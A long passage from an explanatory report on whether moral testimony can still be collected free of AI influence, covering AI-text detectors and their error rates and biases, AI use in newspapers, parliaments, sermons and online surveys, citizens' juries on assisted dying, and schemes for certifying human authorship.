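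The researchers' own classifiers had the same weakness. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse Glimmer's rewrites, although the same approach had caught 99.2% of the previous model's. The classifiers failed most when a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Running a separate classifier for each of the 23 versions caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 in September 2026, and later versions may detect Muse Glimmer better, but the next unusual model could cause the same problem before anyone has tested for it. Someone who collects letters to the editor also seldom knows which model a writer might have used.

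### Readers and chatbots as detectors

Most people are poor at recognising AI text, but practice helps. In 2021 Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers could tell GPT-3's writing from a person's no better than chance. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer recruited people who often used ChatGPT for writing. The majority verdict of five such readers was wrong for only one of 300 articles. An experienced letters editor might do similarly well on full-length articles, but a web crawl contains too much text for people to check by hand.

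Chatbots have also become good at detecting AI writing. Desai and colleagues asked current models who had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully generated ones and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97%. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram. In a smaller sample, the best chatbots were correct about 80% of the time on human texts that a model had reworded or polished. The documents averaged 751 words, several times the length of a typical comment.

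A collector who sends posts to a chatbot in this way can put anonymous writers at risk, because the chatbot may be able to identify them. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written individual Reddit comments, it gave the right username for 69% of those by very active users, without a list of candidates or web access. The man who asked a forum in 2019 whether he had wronged his sister may have written honestly only because he was anonymous.

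### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 letters about assisted dying, and a model wrote 250 of them. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 200 of the model's letters and misses 50. Its specificity, the share of human texts it passes, is 97%, so it passes about 727 of the 750 human letters. Removing the flagged letters leaves about 777, of which the model wrote 50, or about 6%.

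In general, the AI share of the texts kept is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c)

where p is the AI share before filtering, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. With p at 25% and c at 97%, it depends on sensitivity as follows:

| Sensitivity | AI share of the texts kept | Human share of the texts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 8% |
| 80% | 6% | 10% |
| 55% | 13% | 14% |
| 20% | 22% | 31% |
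| 8% | 24% | 53% |

At a sensitivity of 20%, which is possible for light assistance, the filter only reduces the AI share from 25% to 22%. It still removes as many human letters as a more sensitive detector would, so human letters make up a larger share of those removed. Pangram detected only 8% of stories that people wrote from an AI outline. At that sensitivity, more than half of the letters removed would be human.

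These figures apply when nobody is trying to avoid detection, but people who try can often make AI text much harder to detect. An organised campaign that submits thousands of letters has a much stronger reason to try than someone asking a forum for advice. Detectors are therefore likely to miss the largest share of AI text where false testimony is most deliberate.

### Why a rate is easier to estimate than one text

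A detector that makes many mistakes on single letters can still give a good estimate of how many letters are AI text. The flagged share q is made up of correct and false flags:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Here f is the false-positive rate, 1 − c. Solving for p gives (q − f)/(s − f), the same correction used for web pages in the section on filtering by date. It is called the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, the detector flags 22.25% of the letters, so the corrected estimate is (22.25% − 3%)/77% = 25%.

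The correction depends on how many mistakes there are, not on which letters they affect. With 1,000 letters and known error rates, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Even if sensitivity were only 20%, the margin would be about 9 points.

The same error rates give only a probability that any single letter is AI text. A flagged letter in this collection has a 90% chance of being AI text, but if only 2% of the letters were AI text, 65% of the flagged ones would have been written by humans. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. Visokay and colleagues describe the case and note that the author denies using AI. No estimate of how common AI text is among prize entries could show whether this author used it.

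The correction depends on accurate error rates. If a researcher assumes a sensitivity of 80% but the writers used a model for which it is 20%, the detector flags 7.25% of the letters and the formula gives an AI share of 5.5% instead of the true 25%. Researchers can measure the false-positive rate on text from before chatbots, as they did for the web. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires examples of how people currently use AI.

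### AI use in American newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged about 9% of them, roughly 5% as AI-generated and 4% as mixed human and AI writing. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 8% for articles in English and 31% for articles in other languages, most of them in Spanish. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven authors disclosed using AI.

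The researchers separately examined 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 4.56% of the opinion pieces from the summer of 2025, up from 0.1% in 2022. It flagged 0.71% of the papers' other articles from that summer. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. The researchers suggest that guests lack the editing and support that a newsroom gives its staff.

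False alarms can't explain these results. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, or 0.1%. Two of the authors work for Pangram, but this check relies on publication dates, not the company's own tests. Pangram's miss rate is harder to know. About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI text. The corrected share of pieces with AI text is 4.6% if Pangram caught 97% of them and 8.9% if it caught half.

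The researchers also found AI text in advice columns, which consist almost entirely of moral data. Some replies in the syndicated column *Dear Annie* appeared to be AI-generated. In the *Washington Post*, a reader who felt alone in a family struggle received an answer that Pangram labelled partly AI. People who write to an advice columnist usually want the judgment of someone who has seen many similar troubles, and neither they nor anyone who later collects the column as data would know that a model had supplied part of the answer. Even an article that a reporter wrote without AI can contain AI text if the people it quotes used a chatbot to write their statements.

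### A limit on detection and a 150-word comment

In 2023 Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. This is the largest possible gap between how often a test flags AI text and how often it flags human text. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if some test can separate them perfectly.

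The proof concerns AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. By the definition of TV, a detector that flags a share x of human texts can flag at most x + TV of AI texts, and never more than all of them. Averaging that maximum over every x from 0 to 1 gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. Given one human text and one AI text, even the best possible detector would then rate the human text as more likely to be AI-written about a third of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models became better at imitating people.

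Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that detection becomes possible again with more text, as long as TV is above zero. Janga and Zhan explain that this result gives the number of whole texts an ideal detector needs. Suppose a test flags 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, a gap of 0.2. The test is nearly useless on one text. But if 101 independent texts all come from the same source, judging the source by whether the test flags most of them is right about 98% of the time.

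Neither result shows how large TV is for real opinion writing, but tests of detectors give a minimum, because TV must be at least as large as a detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. For fully generated text, Pangram 4's results give a minimum of 0.97, at which the bound allows an AUROC above 0.999. Sadasivan's limit therefore hardly matters for long texts that people take unchanged from today's chatbots. For stories that people wrote from an AI outline, Pangram 4's results give a minimum of only about 0.08. But a detector that Rajendhran and colleagues built to judge ideas instead of wording flagged 68% of the same stories, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts. That raises the minimum to about 0.67, at which the bound is about 0.95, so the limit still allows good detection of these stories.

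A 150-word comment is about 200 tokens long. Janga and Zhan tested the detector Binoculars on passages of this length and shorter, taken from encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. They set a separate threshold for each length so that Binoculars would flag 5% of human texts. It caught 59% of fully generated passages at 200 tokens, 29% at 100 and 11% at 10. The AI text came from two small open models. A trained classifier might do better.

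They also derive that, if a detector's score is an average over tokens, the length of text it needs is proportional to 1/d², where d is the average difference between the scores of AI and human tokens. If light editing halves the difference, the detector needs four times as much text. For one simple score based on word probabilities, they estimate that catching 80% of AI passages would take about 1,100 tokens, more than five such comments. A threshold set for longer passages can also be badly wrong for short ones. With the threshold for 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. They recommend that a detector report "not enough text" when a passage is too short.

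Chakraborty's reply is little help with a single comment, because there is no more text to collect. It could help with an account that has posted a hundred comments, but only if the person used AI for all or none of them, and many people probably ask a chatbot about some quarrels and not others. Nobody appears to have measured the total variation distance for single comments whose writers took only an argument from a chatbot. If it is small, as seems likely, Sadasivan's limit is more relevant to those comments than Chakraborty's reply.

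### Assistance with ideas

In August 2026 the AI-text detector Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the article, saying it expressed Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Pangram's result doesn't contradict Gigot, because the detector assesses only the wording.

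IdeaLens, a detector built by Rajendhran and colleagues, tries to determine whether a text's ideas came from a person or an AI. A language model first reduces the text to an outline of its claims and their order, which removes most of the original wording. The researchers trained a classifier on a million such outlines, using Pangram's classifications of the full texts as labels. They assumed that when a person wrote the words, the ideas were usually that person's own.

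The researchers then had 17 computer scientists write 50 stories in their own words from AI outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories as AI, and Pangram flagged 8%. When models wrote documents from complete human outlines, IdeaLens flagged 7% and Pangram 92%. IdeaLens also classified the ideas in Druckenmiller's article as AI, though the researchers stress that this is only a prediction. Desai and colleagues asked chatbots to judge the same 50 stories. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas correctly in 98% of them, and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

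These results show that ideas can reveal AI assistance even when the wording does not, but assistance is harder to detect in opinion writing. The people in the experiment followed a complete plan for a story of about 500 words, whereas someone writing a short comment may take a single point from a chatbot, such as the burden argument against euthanasia. People made that argument long before chatbots, so its presence does not show that a chatbot supplied it. Assistance is even harder to detect in the letter that the bus driver wrote by hand after his evenings with a chatbot, because every detail in it is his own.

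Opinion writing is also formulaic, as editorials by both people and AI often state a view, concede one objection and end with a demand. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which literature reviews were especially prone to false alarms, presumably because their style is formulaic. Rajendhran and colleagues found that IdeaLens gives higher AI scores to generic ideas and lower ones to ideas that cite specific sources or discuss drawbacks. A man who sincerely writes that life is sacred and that the law must protect the weak could therefore get a higher AI score than a professional columnist. The five false flags among older newspaper columns show that this problem is small for Pangram on long, edited articles. Nobody appears to have run the same check on short moral comments.

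### Whose opinions a filter removes

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but almost none of those by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven misclassified had especially low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their wording, so a limited vocabulary may have made them look machine-made. After ChatGPT revised the students' word choices to sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays.

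The finding still holds for some detectors but not for all. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none as AI-written, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, RADAR flagged 88%, and a detector based on how highly a model ranks each word flagged all. After a native speaker had edited the manuscripts, RADAR still flagged 86%, so academic prose probably triggered it more than non-native English did. The study had no comparison group of native writers and tested no commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the texts.

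Short texts may be the remaining problem. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by Turnitin, which sells an AI detector. In that report, the detector's false alarms differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Most comments on a moral forum are shorter than that. The paper also notes anecdotal evidence that detectors and people mistake autistic writers' style for AI.

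Differences in error rates could change whose moral views remain. Suppose non-native speakers wrote 100 of 1,000 letters, all without AI, and a filter wrongly flags 20% of their letters and 1% of everyone else's. Their share of the remaining letters falls from 10% to 8.2%. Now suppose half of them wrote in their own language and had a chatbot translate their letters, and the filter catches 90% of these translations. The non-native speakers' share then falls to 4.8%. The filter would probably remove the Polish care worker's letter.

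Detectors also miss more AI text in some languages than in others. On texts in languages other than English, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open model caught 36% of AI text and Pangram 4 caught 71%. A filter could therefore remove sincere writing by many immigrants from an English collection while leaving much of the AI text in a German or Chinese one.

At the three national newspapers, a filter based on Pangram would keep nearly all the work of regular columnists and remove more of the guest pieces. Applied to the whole audit, it would remove a larger share of articles from small local papers and almost a third of those in languages other than English. Much of the removed text may be AI-generated, but the filter would also remove the human opinions in mixed articles. A collector could publish how much was removed from each newspaper or language, but on an anonymous forum nobody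 would know which groups' testimony had been removed.

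## Settings where people still express moral views without AI

A collector could record people where they have little chance to consult a chatbot, instead of filtering text after people have written it. These settings differ in exposure, which is how much AI tools could have affected a moral statement. AI can help draft the statement, influence the speaker beforehand, or affect how the statement is recorded.

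Suppose the bus driver rings a radio phone-in about euthanasia instead of writing to a newspaper. If he reads out a paragraph that a chatbot wrote for him, his testimony is exposed to AI through drafting. If he speaks without a script but formed his view during his evenings with the chatbot, the exposure comes through earlier influence. If the station's software transcribes "I couldn't do it" as "I could do it", it changes his testimony after he has given it.

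The table compares eight settings. Its entries are judgments based on how each setting usually works, not measurements.

| Setting | Drafting | Earlier influence | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face survey | Very low | Same as the public | Low for ticked boxes, higher for transcribed answers |
| Citizens' assembly | Low in discussion, higher in written statements | Same as the public, plus briefing papers | High if software transcribes or summarises |
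| Jury deliberation | Very low | Same as the public | Usually no record at all |
| Court testimony | Low for spoken answers, higher for written statements | Same as the public, plus lawyers' preparation | Low with a human court reporter |
| Oral history | Low | Probably lower, since many speakers are old | Depends on who transcribes and edits |
| Phone-in radio | Moderate, since callers can read from a script | Same as the public | Low if the audio survives |
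| Supervised handwritten essay | Low, apart from memorised passages | Probably high among students | Low until software reads the handwriting |
| Community with little internet access | Very low | Lowest | High if software translates |

The use of AI in drafting is the easiest influence to prevent, because a supervisor can collect everyone's phones. Collectors can also correct errors in recording if they keep the audio or the original paper. Earlier influence is much harder to exclude. Students who write an essay by hand in an exam hall may have discussed the topic with a chatbot the week before, and even in a village without internet access, a nurse or a broadcaster may pass on what a chatbot told them. AI text is rarer on .gov, .edu and non-English web pages, but this is weak evidence that chatbots didn't influence the people who wrote them.

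Jury discussions would be a good source, since twelve people argue about whether someone deserves blame. But in England, a juror who reveals those discussions usually commits an offence.

### ChatGPT's words in unscripted speech

People have little chance to draft unscripted speech, so if words that ChatGPT favours become more common in it, speakers have probably absorbed them. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this on podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended the study to April 2026. They began with 1.4 million English episodes and kept the 824,634 in which at least two people took turns speaking and a classifier judged from the audio that the speech was unscripted.

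The researchers identified the words ChatGPT favours by having several GPT models polish human texts and comparing word frequencies before and after. They then estimated how common each favoured word would have been without ChatGPT, using a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mix followed the favoured word's frequency before November 2022. If the two frequencies diverge after that date, ChatGPT is a likely cause.

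In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected from its control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The excess was 32% in education and 31% in business, while sports podcasts showed a slight decline. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount, and two credibly declined. The researchers also found the pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but speakers often script such talks.

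"Delve" later fell to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts. The fall began around when OpenAI released a newer model to free users and the word became widely known as a sign of AI writing. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoid words that could make them seem inauthentic. People seldom come to recognize a moral opinion as a chatbot's in this way, so they would have less reason to drop one they had picked up.

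The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment took a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

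A smaller study with a different design found a similar but less consistent change. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared equal numbers of podcast episodes from before and after 2022, totalling 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. The 20 AI-associated words that appeared in them became about 23% more common on average, while the average change for their synonyms, about 3%, could have been chance. "Surpass" more than doubled, but "crucial" and "realm" declined. "Delve" rose by 47%, but it was so rare that this could also have been chance.

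Both studies measured vocabulary, not moral views. Yakura and colleagues left out religion and spirituality podcasts, which probably contain a lot of moral talk, because only 16% of the episodes in a first sample were conversations. Teng and colleagues found a lasting shift in moral judgments, but in people's ratings rather than their speech. A similar study of spoken moral views would need recordings of comparable people discussing the same question before and after 2022. It would also need a substitute for the synthetic control, such as moral opinions that chatbots neither favour nor avoid, which are hard to think of.

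### Sermons and speeches

People also read prepared text aloud, so a recording of someone speaking can still contain a chatbot's draft. *New Research*, from Barna, an American firm that studies churches, reports that 24% of pastors use AI to write or edit sermons. In early 2024, 12% said they were comfortable using AI to write sermons, but that question measured comfort rather than use, so the figures don't show that use has doubled. Barna describes AI as more of a research partner than an author. Research help can still matter for moral data, because a pastor who asks a chatbot for angles on forgiveness may preach the chatbot's argument in his own words.

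Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) takes the finding in its title from a survey by Lifeway Research. Someone who collected only sermons written without AI would therefore draw disproportionately on older, rural pastors.

The best figures on AI use in parliaments are for written motions. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, a detector found AI-assisted passages in almost 10% of about 3,000 Swedish motions from the latest session. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* gives a figure of 243 out of about 4,200 Westminster motions, or nearly 6%, over several years. No politician had openly disclosed using AI.

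The evidence on speeches is mostly anecdotal. A Labour MP told PoliticsHome that many of his colleagues draft speeches with ChatGPT, and that his team treats the phrase "I rise to speak in support of" as a sign of this. Politicians used that phrase long before chatbots, so it is weak evidence that any one speech was written with AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that members of the US Congress and their staff write speeches with AI. One staff member pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. A parliamentary record still shows who spoke and when, but it is now weaker evidence of where the argument came from.

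### Online surveys and paid crowd work

Online surveys and crowd work were a cheap source of human judgments before chatbots, but researchers began to worry about them soon after chatbots arrived. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise scientific abstracts had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about 30% and found that asking workers not to use models and making copying harder roughly halved it. These figures are not a good guide to how often people use chatbots in opinion surveys, because summarising is a task that chatbots do well and few people enjoy.

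In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes whole surveys under an invented identity, giving consistent answers about its supposed rent, children and opinions. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Coherent answers therefore no longer prove that a person gave them.

The experiment does not show how many such programs are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey from a supplied link does not prove that a program can keep an account on a survey platform for months without detection. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check the result. One of them works for Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants for research, and another used to advise it. The journal that published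 Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

Prolific also funded a count of automated respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses showed poorer comprehension than real chatbots did on the same survey, so older, simpler bots may have produced them. Westwood replied that outsiders can't verify the figures because Prolific has not released the tool.

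The best evidence on people who consult a chatbot comes from their chat histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, to the 712,930 submissions they made to more than 127,000 studies since December 2022. The workers used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and this share did not rise over three years. Just 21 workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. However, most of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers could not see.

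This helps explain why published figures differ so much. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants said they had used language models for open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that 68% of their workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. A large share of workers can have used a model at some point even if they wrote nearly all their submissions without one.

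Moral questions are affected too, because in 55% of the assisted submissions people used ChatGPT to give attitudes, preferences or other personal answers. If 1% of answers to a yes-or-no question on assisted dying are false, the result is off by at most one percentage point. But the same error rate would be a serious problem for someone looking for a moral view that only 1% of people hold.

Countermeasures against AI use work unevenly. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of 250 people, found signs of language-model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no use, though with so few people the true rate could still be about 6%. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers, but about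 half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study involved ratings, choices or other fixed answers. Researchers also paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI.

Screening for bogus respondents can make a survey worse. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 people from November 2024. One sign of a bogus respondent was answering yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, which hardly any honest person would do. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a voter register raised the share who did this from 7% to 12%, because many honest people had declined to give their names. Screening with questions that have an obvious true answer, such as whether someone had visited the International Space Station, cut the share to 1%. Mercer adds that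 surveys of people recruited offline at random are generally immune to bogus respondents.

None of these checks addresses the influence of earlier chatbot use. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. Many unaided answers on the platform therefore come from people who regularly talk to a chatbot.

### A citizens' jury on assisted dying

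In a citizens' jury or assembly, people chosen by lottery hear evidence on a question, discuss it and make recommendations. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Exploring public views on assisted dying* is the final report on a jury that considered whether England should change its law. *Citizens' Jury exploring public views on assisted dying*, by Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that ran the sessions, describes a jury of 30 people who met over eight weeks from April to June 2024. Humanists UK's *Citizens’ jury calls for legalisation of assisted dying* (2024) reports that 20 of 28 members favoured a change.

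Such a jury produces several kinds of record. In an interim report, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published the main votes and the recommendations in the jurors' own words, and announced a later analysis of their reasons and a film of the process. Votes are easy to count but don't include the reasons behind them. The recommendations record conclusions the group could agree on, though they may not show who gave way to whom.

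A full transcript would preserve much more. Suppose a juror says in the second week that dying people should decide for themselves. In the fifth week, after hearing from a hospice nurse, she says she would still want that for herself but worries about her brother, who agrees to whatever his doctors suggest. The transcript would show what changed her mind and which part of her view she kept, though it would omit her tone and probably her pauses.

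The amount of text depends mostly on whether someone records the small groups. Suppose a jury meets for 30 hours, 15 in full session and 15 in four groups that talk at the same time. At 150 words a minute, the full sessions produce 135,000 words, many of them from witnesses, and the groups produce 540,000. The total is 675,000 words, or roughly 900,000 tokens, which is about the length of 40 of the podcast episodes that Anderson and colleagues used. Matching the earlier rough guess of 10 billion tokens of openly moral text would take over 11,000 such juries.

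AI could influence a citizens' jury at several points. Jurors who meet over eight weeks spend most of that time at home, where any of them can ask a chatbot about assisted dying. The briefing papers matter more because every juror reads them. Leah Holmes Consulting's *Evaluation of a Citizens’ Jury and survey process* (2025) lists expert witnesses, an advisory board and a content group among the contributors to its review of the Nuffield project. In a briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that the issues emerged from the jurors' discussions, informed by what witnesses had told them. If a chatbot drafted the papers for a future jury, its choice of issues could influence all the jurors, including those who had never used one.

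Transcription software causes smaller but more numerous errors. The program that Yakura and colleagues used gets about 5% of words wrong on common test recordings. At that rate, this transcript would contain nearly 34,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" reverses a moral judgment. Software can also create false trends. The researchers noticed that "um" suddenly became more frequent in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to a program that writes it down. Someone who treated "um" as a sign of moral doubt would have concluded that speakers were becoming less certain.

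Summarizing is the riskiest step, because a model that reduces 675,000 words to ten pages has to select which reasons to include. The juror's worry about her brother could become "concerns about coercion", a phrase that fits many debates on assisted dying and leaves out what she noticed about him. Keeping the recordings would let a later reader recover her words.

### What a collector gives up

Twenty votes out of 28 is 71%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points even if the jurors' votes were independent. The votes were not independent, because the jurors heard the same witnesses and discussed the question together for weeks. If the correlation between any two jurors' votes were 0.2, the 28 votes would be equivalent to only about four independent ones. A jury is therefore much better for learning how people reason than for estimating how many hold a view.

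Who takes part also matters. FATE's *Assisted dying law change backed by ‘citizens’ jury’* reports that campaigners questioned the exercise because most of the people recruited already favoured a change. That is a weak objection on its own, since a representative jury should start with such a majority if the public favours a change. But because of that majority, the final vote shows little about what the discussion changed unless someone compares it with each juror's initial opinion.

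Communities with little internet access differ more from the public. Their members are often older, poorer or less educated than average and may speak a minority language. If 10% of a country's people are offline, and half of them support assisted dying compared with 72% of everyone else, national support is about 70%. A collector who interviews only offline people would underestimate it by 20 points. In an online survey where a chatbot wrote 1% of the answers, those answers could shift the result by at most one point. Low exposure to chatbots justifies choosing an offline community only if the collector wants to know how that particular community thinks, or believes that chatbots have already changed everyone else's views a great deal.

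Consent is harder to get here than in a tick-box survey. A juror who agrees to appear in a report and a film has not agreed to let a company train a model on her account of her mother's death. The account also involves her mother, who can no longer consent, and her brother, who was never asked. Removing names may not protect people in a group of 28, since relatives could recognise the story. Once a model has been trained on the story, the company can't easily remove it. Organisers could ask for separate permission for each use, but the people who refuse may be those with the most painful experiences, and their absence would change the moral content of the collection.

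### Whether exposure would stay low

People have rarely used chatbots in these settings, partly because they had little to gain by it. If AI developers began to pay well for recordings of unaided moral discussion, more people would have a reason to fake it. Paid surveys attracted fraud before chatbots were common. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher found social networks where people exchanged advice on getting into surveys and bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker numbers. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI assistance was more common in studies that paid more, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

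People can have political motives as well as financial ones. A campaign that knew a phone-in or an assembly would help shape a chatbot's views on euthanasia could give callers scripts or give volunteers prepared stories. Collectors could also increase exposure to AI. A team that arrives in a remote village with translation software and a list of questions drafted by a model has introduced two of the three routes of exposure before anyone answers.

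Random selection makes the data harder to manipulate, because people who want to influence it can't volunteer. A collector could also pay everyone the same fee whatever they say, ask some questions without notice, and keep the audio. These measures would protect drafting and recording fairly well, though outsiders would still need proof that the collector had followed them. They wouldn't prevent earlier influence, so a jury in 2030 could speak without notes and still repeat arguments that many of its members first heard from a chatbot.

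## Certifying that a text is human

The organisers of a citizens' jury can see how its members reach their views, but a stranger who downloads the transcript in 2036 cannot. A certificate could give that reader some of the organisers' knowledge. In a certificate, someone other than the reader vouches for a statement about a text's provenance, meaning the evidence of who or what produced the text and how.

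### Four claims about one letter

A certificate of human authorship could mean that a real person takes responsibility for the text, that this person wrote out the words, that no language model contributed, or that the view is the person's own. Each of these claims is harder to support than the one before.

To rule out a chatbot's help with a text, a certifier has to know about all the time in which the writer could have asked for it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal, likes the answer, copies it out by hand, signs it and posts it to a newspaper. Her passport can confirm that she exists, and a camera above her desk could confirm that she wrote down every word. But the camera would reveal the chatbot's contribution only if it also showed her phone. If she had memorised the answer on the bus, the footage would show nothing suspicious.

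Nobody can observe whether the view is hers. She may have held it for years and found that the chatbot expressed it well, or she may have adopted it that afternoon. In the first case the view is her own, though a model wrote the letter, as with the Polish care worker. The bus driver wrote every word himself, but his view may have come from a chatbot. A certifier therefore can't establish that a view is someone's own by proving the other three claims.

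### Declarations and licensed marks

The easiest method is to ask writers whether they used a model. If 250 of 1,000 letters were written with a model's help and 80% of those writers admit it, removing their letters leaves 800, of which 50, or about 6%, are AI-assisted. A detector that catches 80% of AI-assisted letters leaves about the same share but also removes some human letters, which honest declarations never do. However, people may stop answering honestly once the answer matters.

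The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has turned the declaration into a licensed mark called "Human Authored". The Guild opened it to the public in March 2026 after a trial with members (Somers, 2026, *Authors Guild Officially Launches Human Authored Certification Program*). According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an author proves her identity and then signs an agreement for each book promising that it contains no more than a trivial amount of AI text. She gets a registration number, which readers can look up, and an image to print on the cover. Certification is free for members and costs others $10 a title.

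The rules mostly concern wording. An author may use a spelling checker but may not have a model rewrite whole sentences. She may use AI for outlining and brainstorming "at a very high level", as long as none of its text ends up in the book. A certified book on euthanasia could therefore contain the burden argument because a chatbot suggested it.

The Guild does not test the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test. It points out that publishers also rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original, and that breaking such a promise has legal consequences. An author who misuses the mark breaches a contract, infringes a trademark and may owe significant damages. This should make people more careful than a tick-box would. But a dishonest author will compare the gain from the mark, g, with the loss if caught, L, multiplied by the probability of being caught, d. Lying pays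 if

g > d × L

If the mark brought in an extra $2,000 and the penalty were $50,000, lying would pay whenever the chance of being caught was below 4%. The Guild is confident that the risks outweigh any benefit, but nobody knows the actual chance of being caught, and without a reliable test it could be small.

The mark is currently available only for books, though the Guild plans to add articles and shorter works. It would suit forums badly, because someone who posted anonymously in 2019 to ask whether he had wronged his sister would probably not have paid a fee and shown his passport to do so.

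### Keystrokes and drafts

A writing program can also record how a text was written. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document, and since 2024 Grammarly's Authorship feature has tracked which passages someone typed, pasted or generated with AI. A full log stores every keypress with its time, so a reader can replay the writing and see where the writer paused, deleted text or moved a paragraph.

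Such a log might reveal the woman's copying if she typed the text instead of writing it by hand. People tend to pause less to think and to revise less when they copy a text than when they compose one. In 2024 Scott Crossley and colleagues showed that a classifier could use these differences to separate composed essays from transcribed ones, but their participants had no reason to disguise the copying. Someone who wanted to hide it could add a few pauses and deletions, or use a program that types a prepared text with humanlike mistakes. And if the woman read the chatbot's answer, closed the window and wrote up its argument from memory, the log would look like composition because she would be composing the sentences herself.

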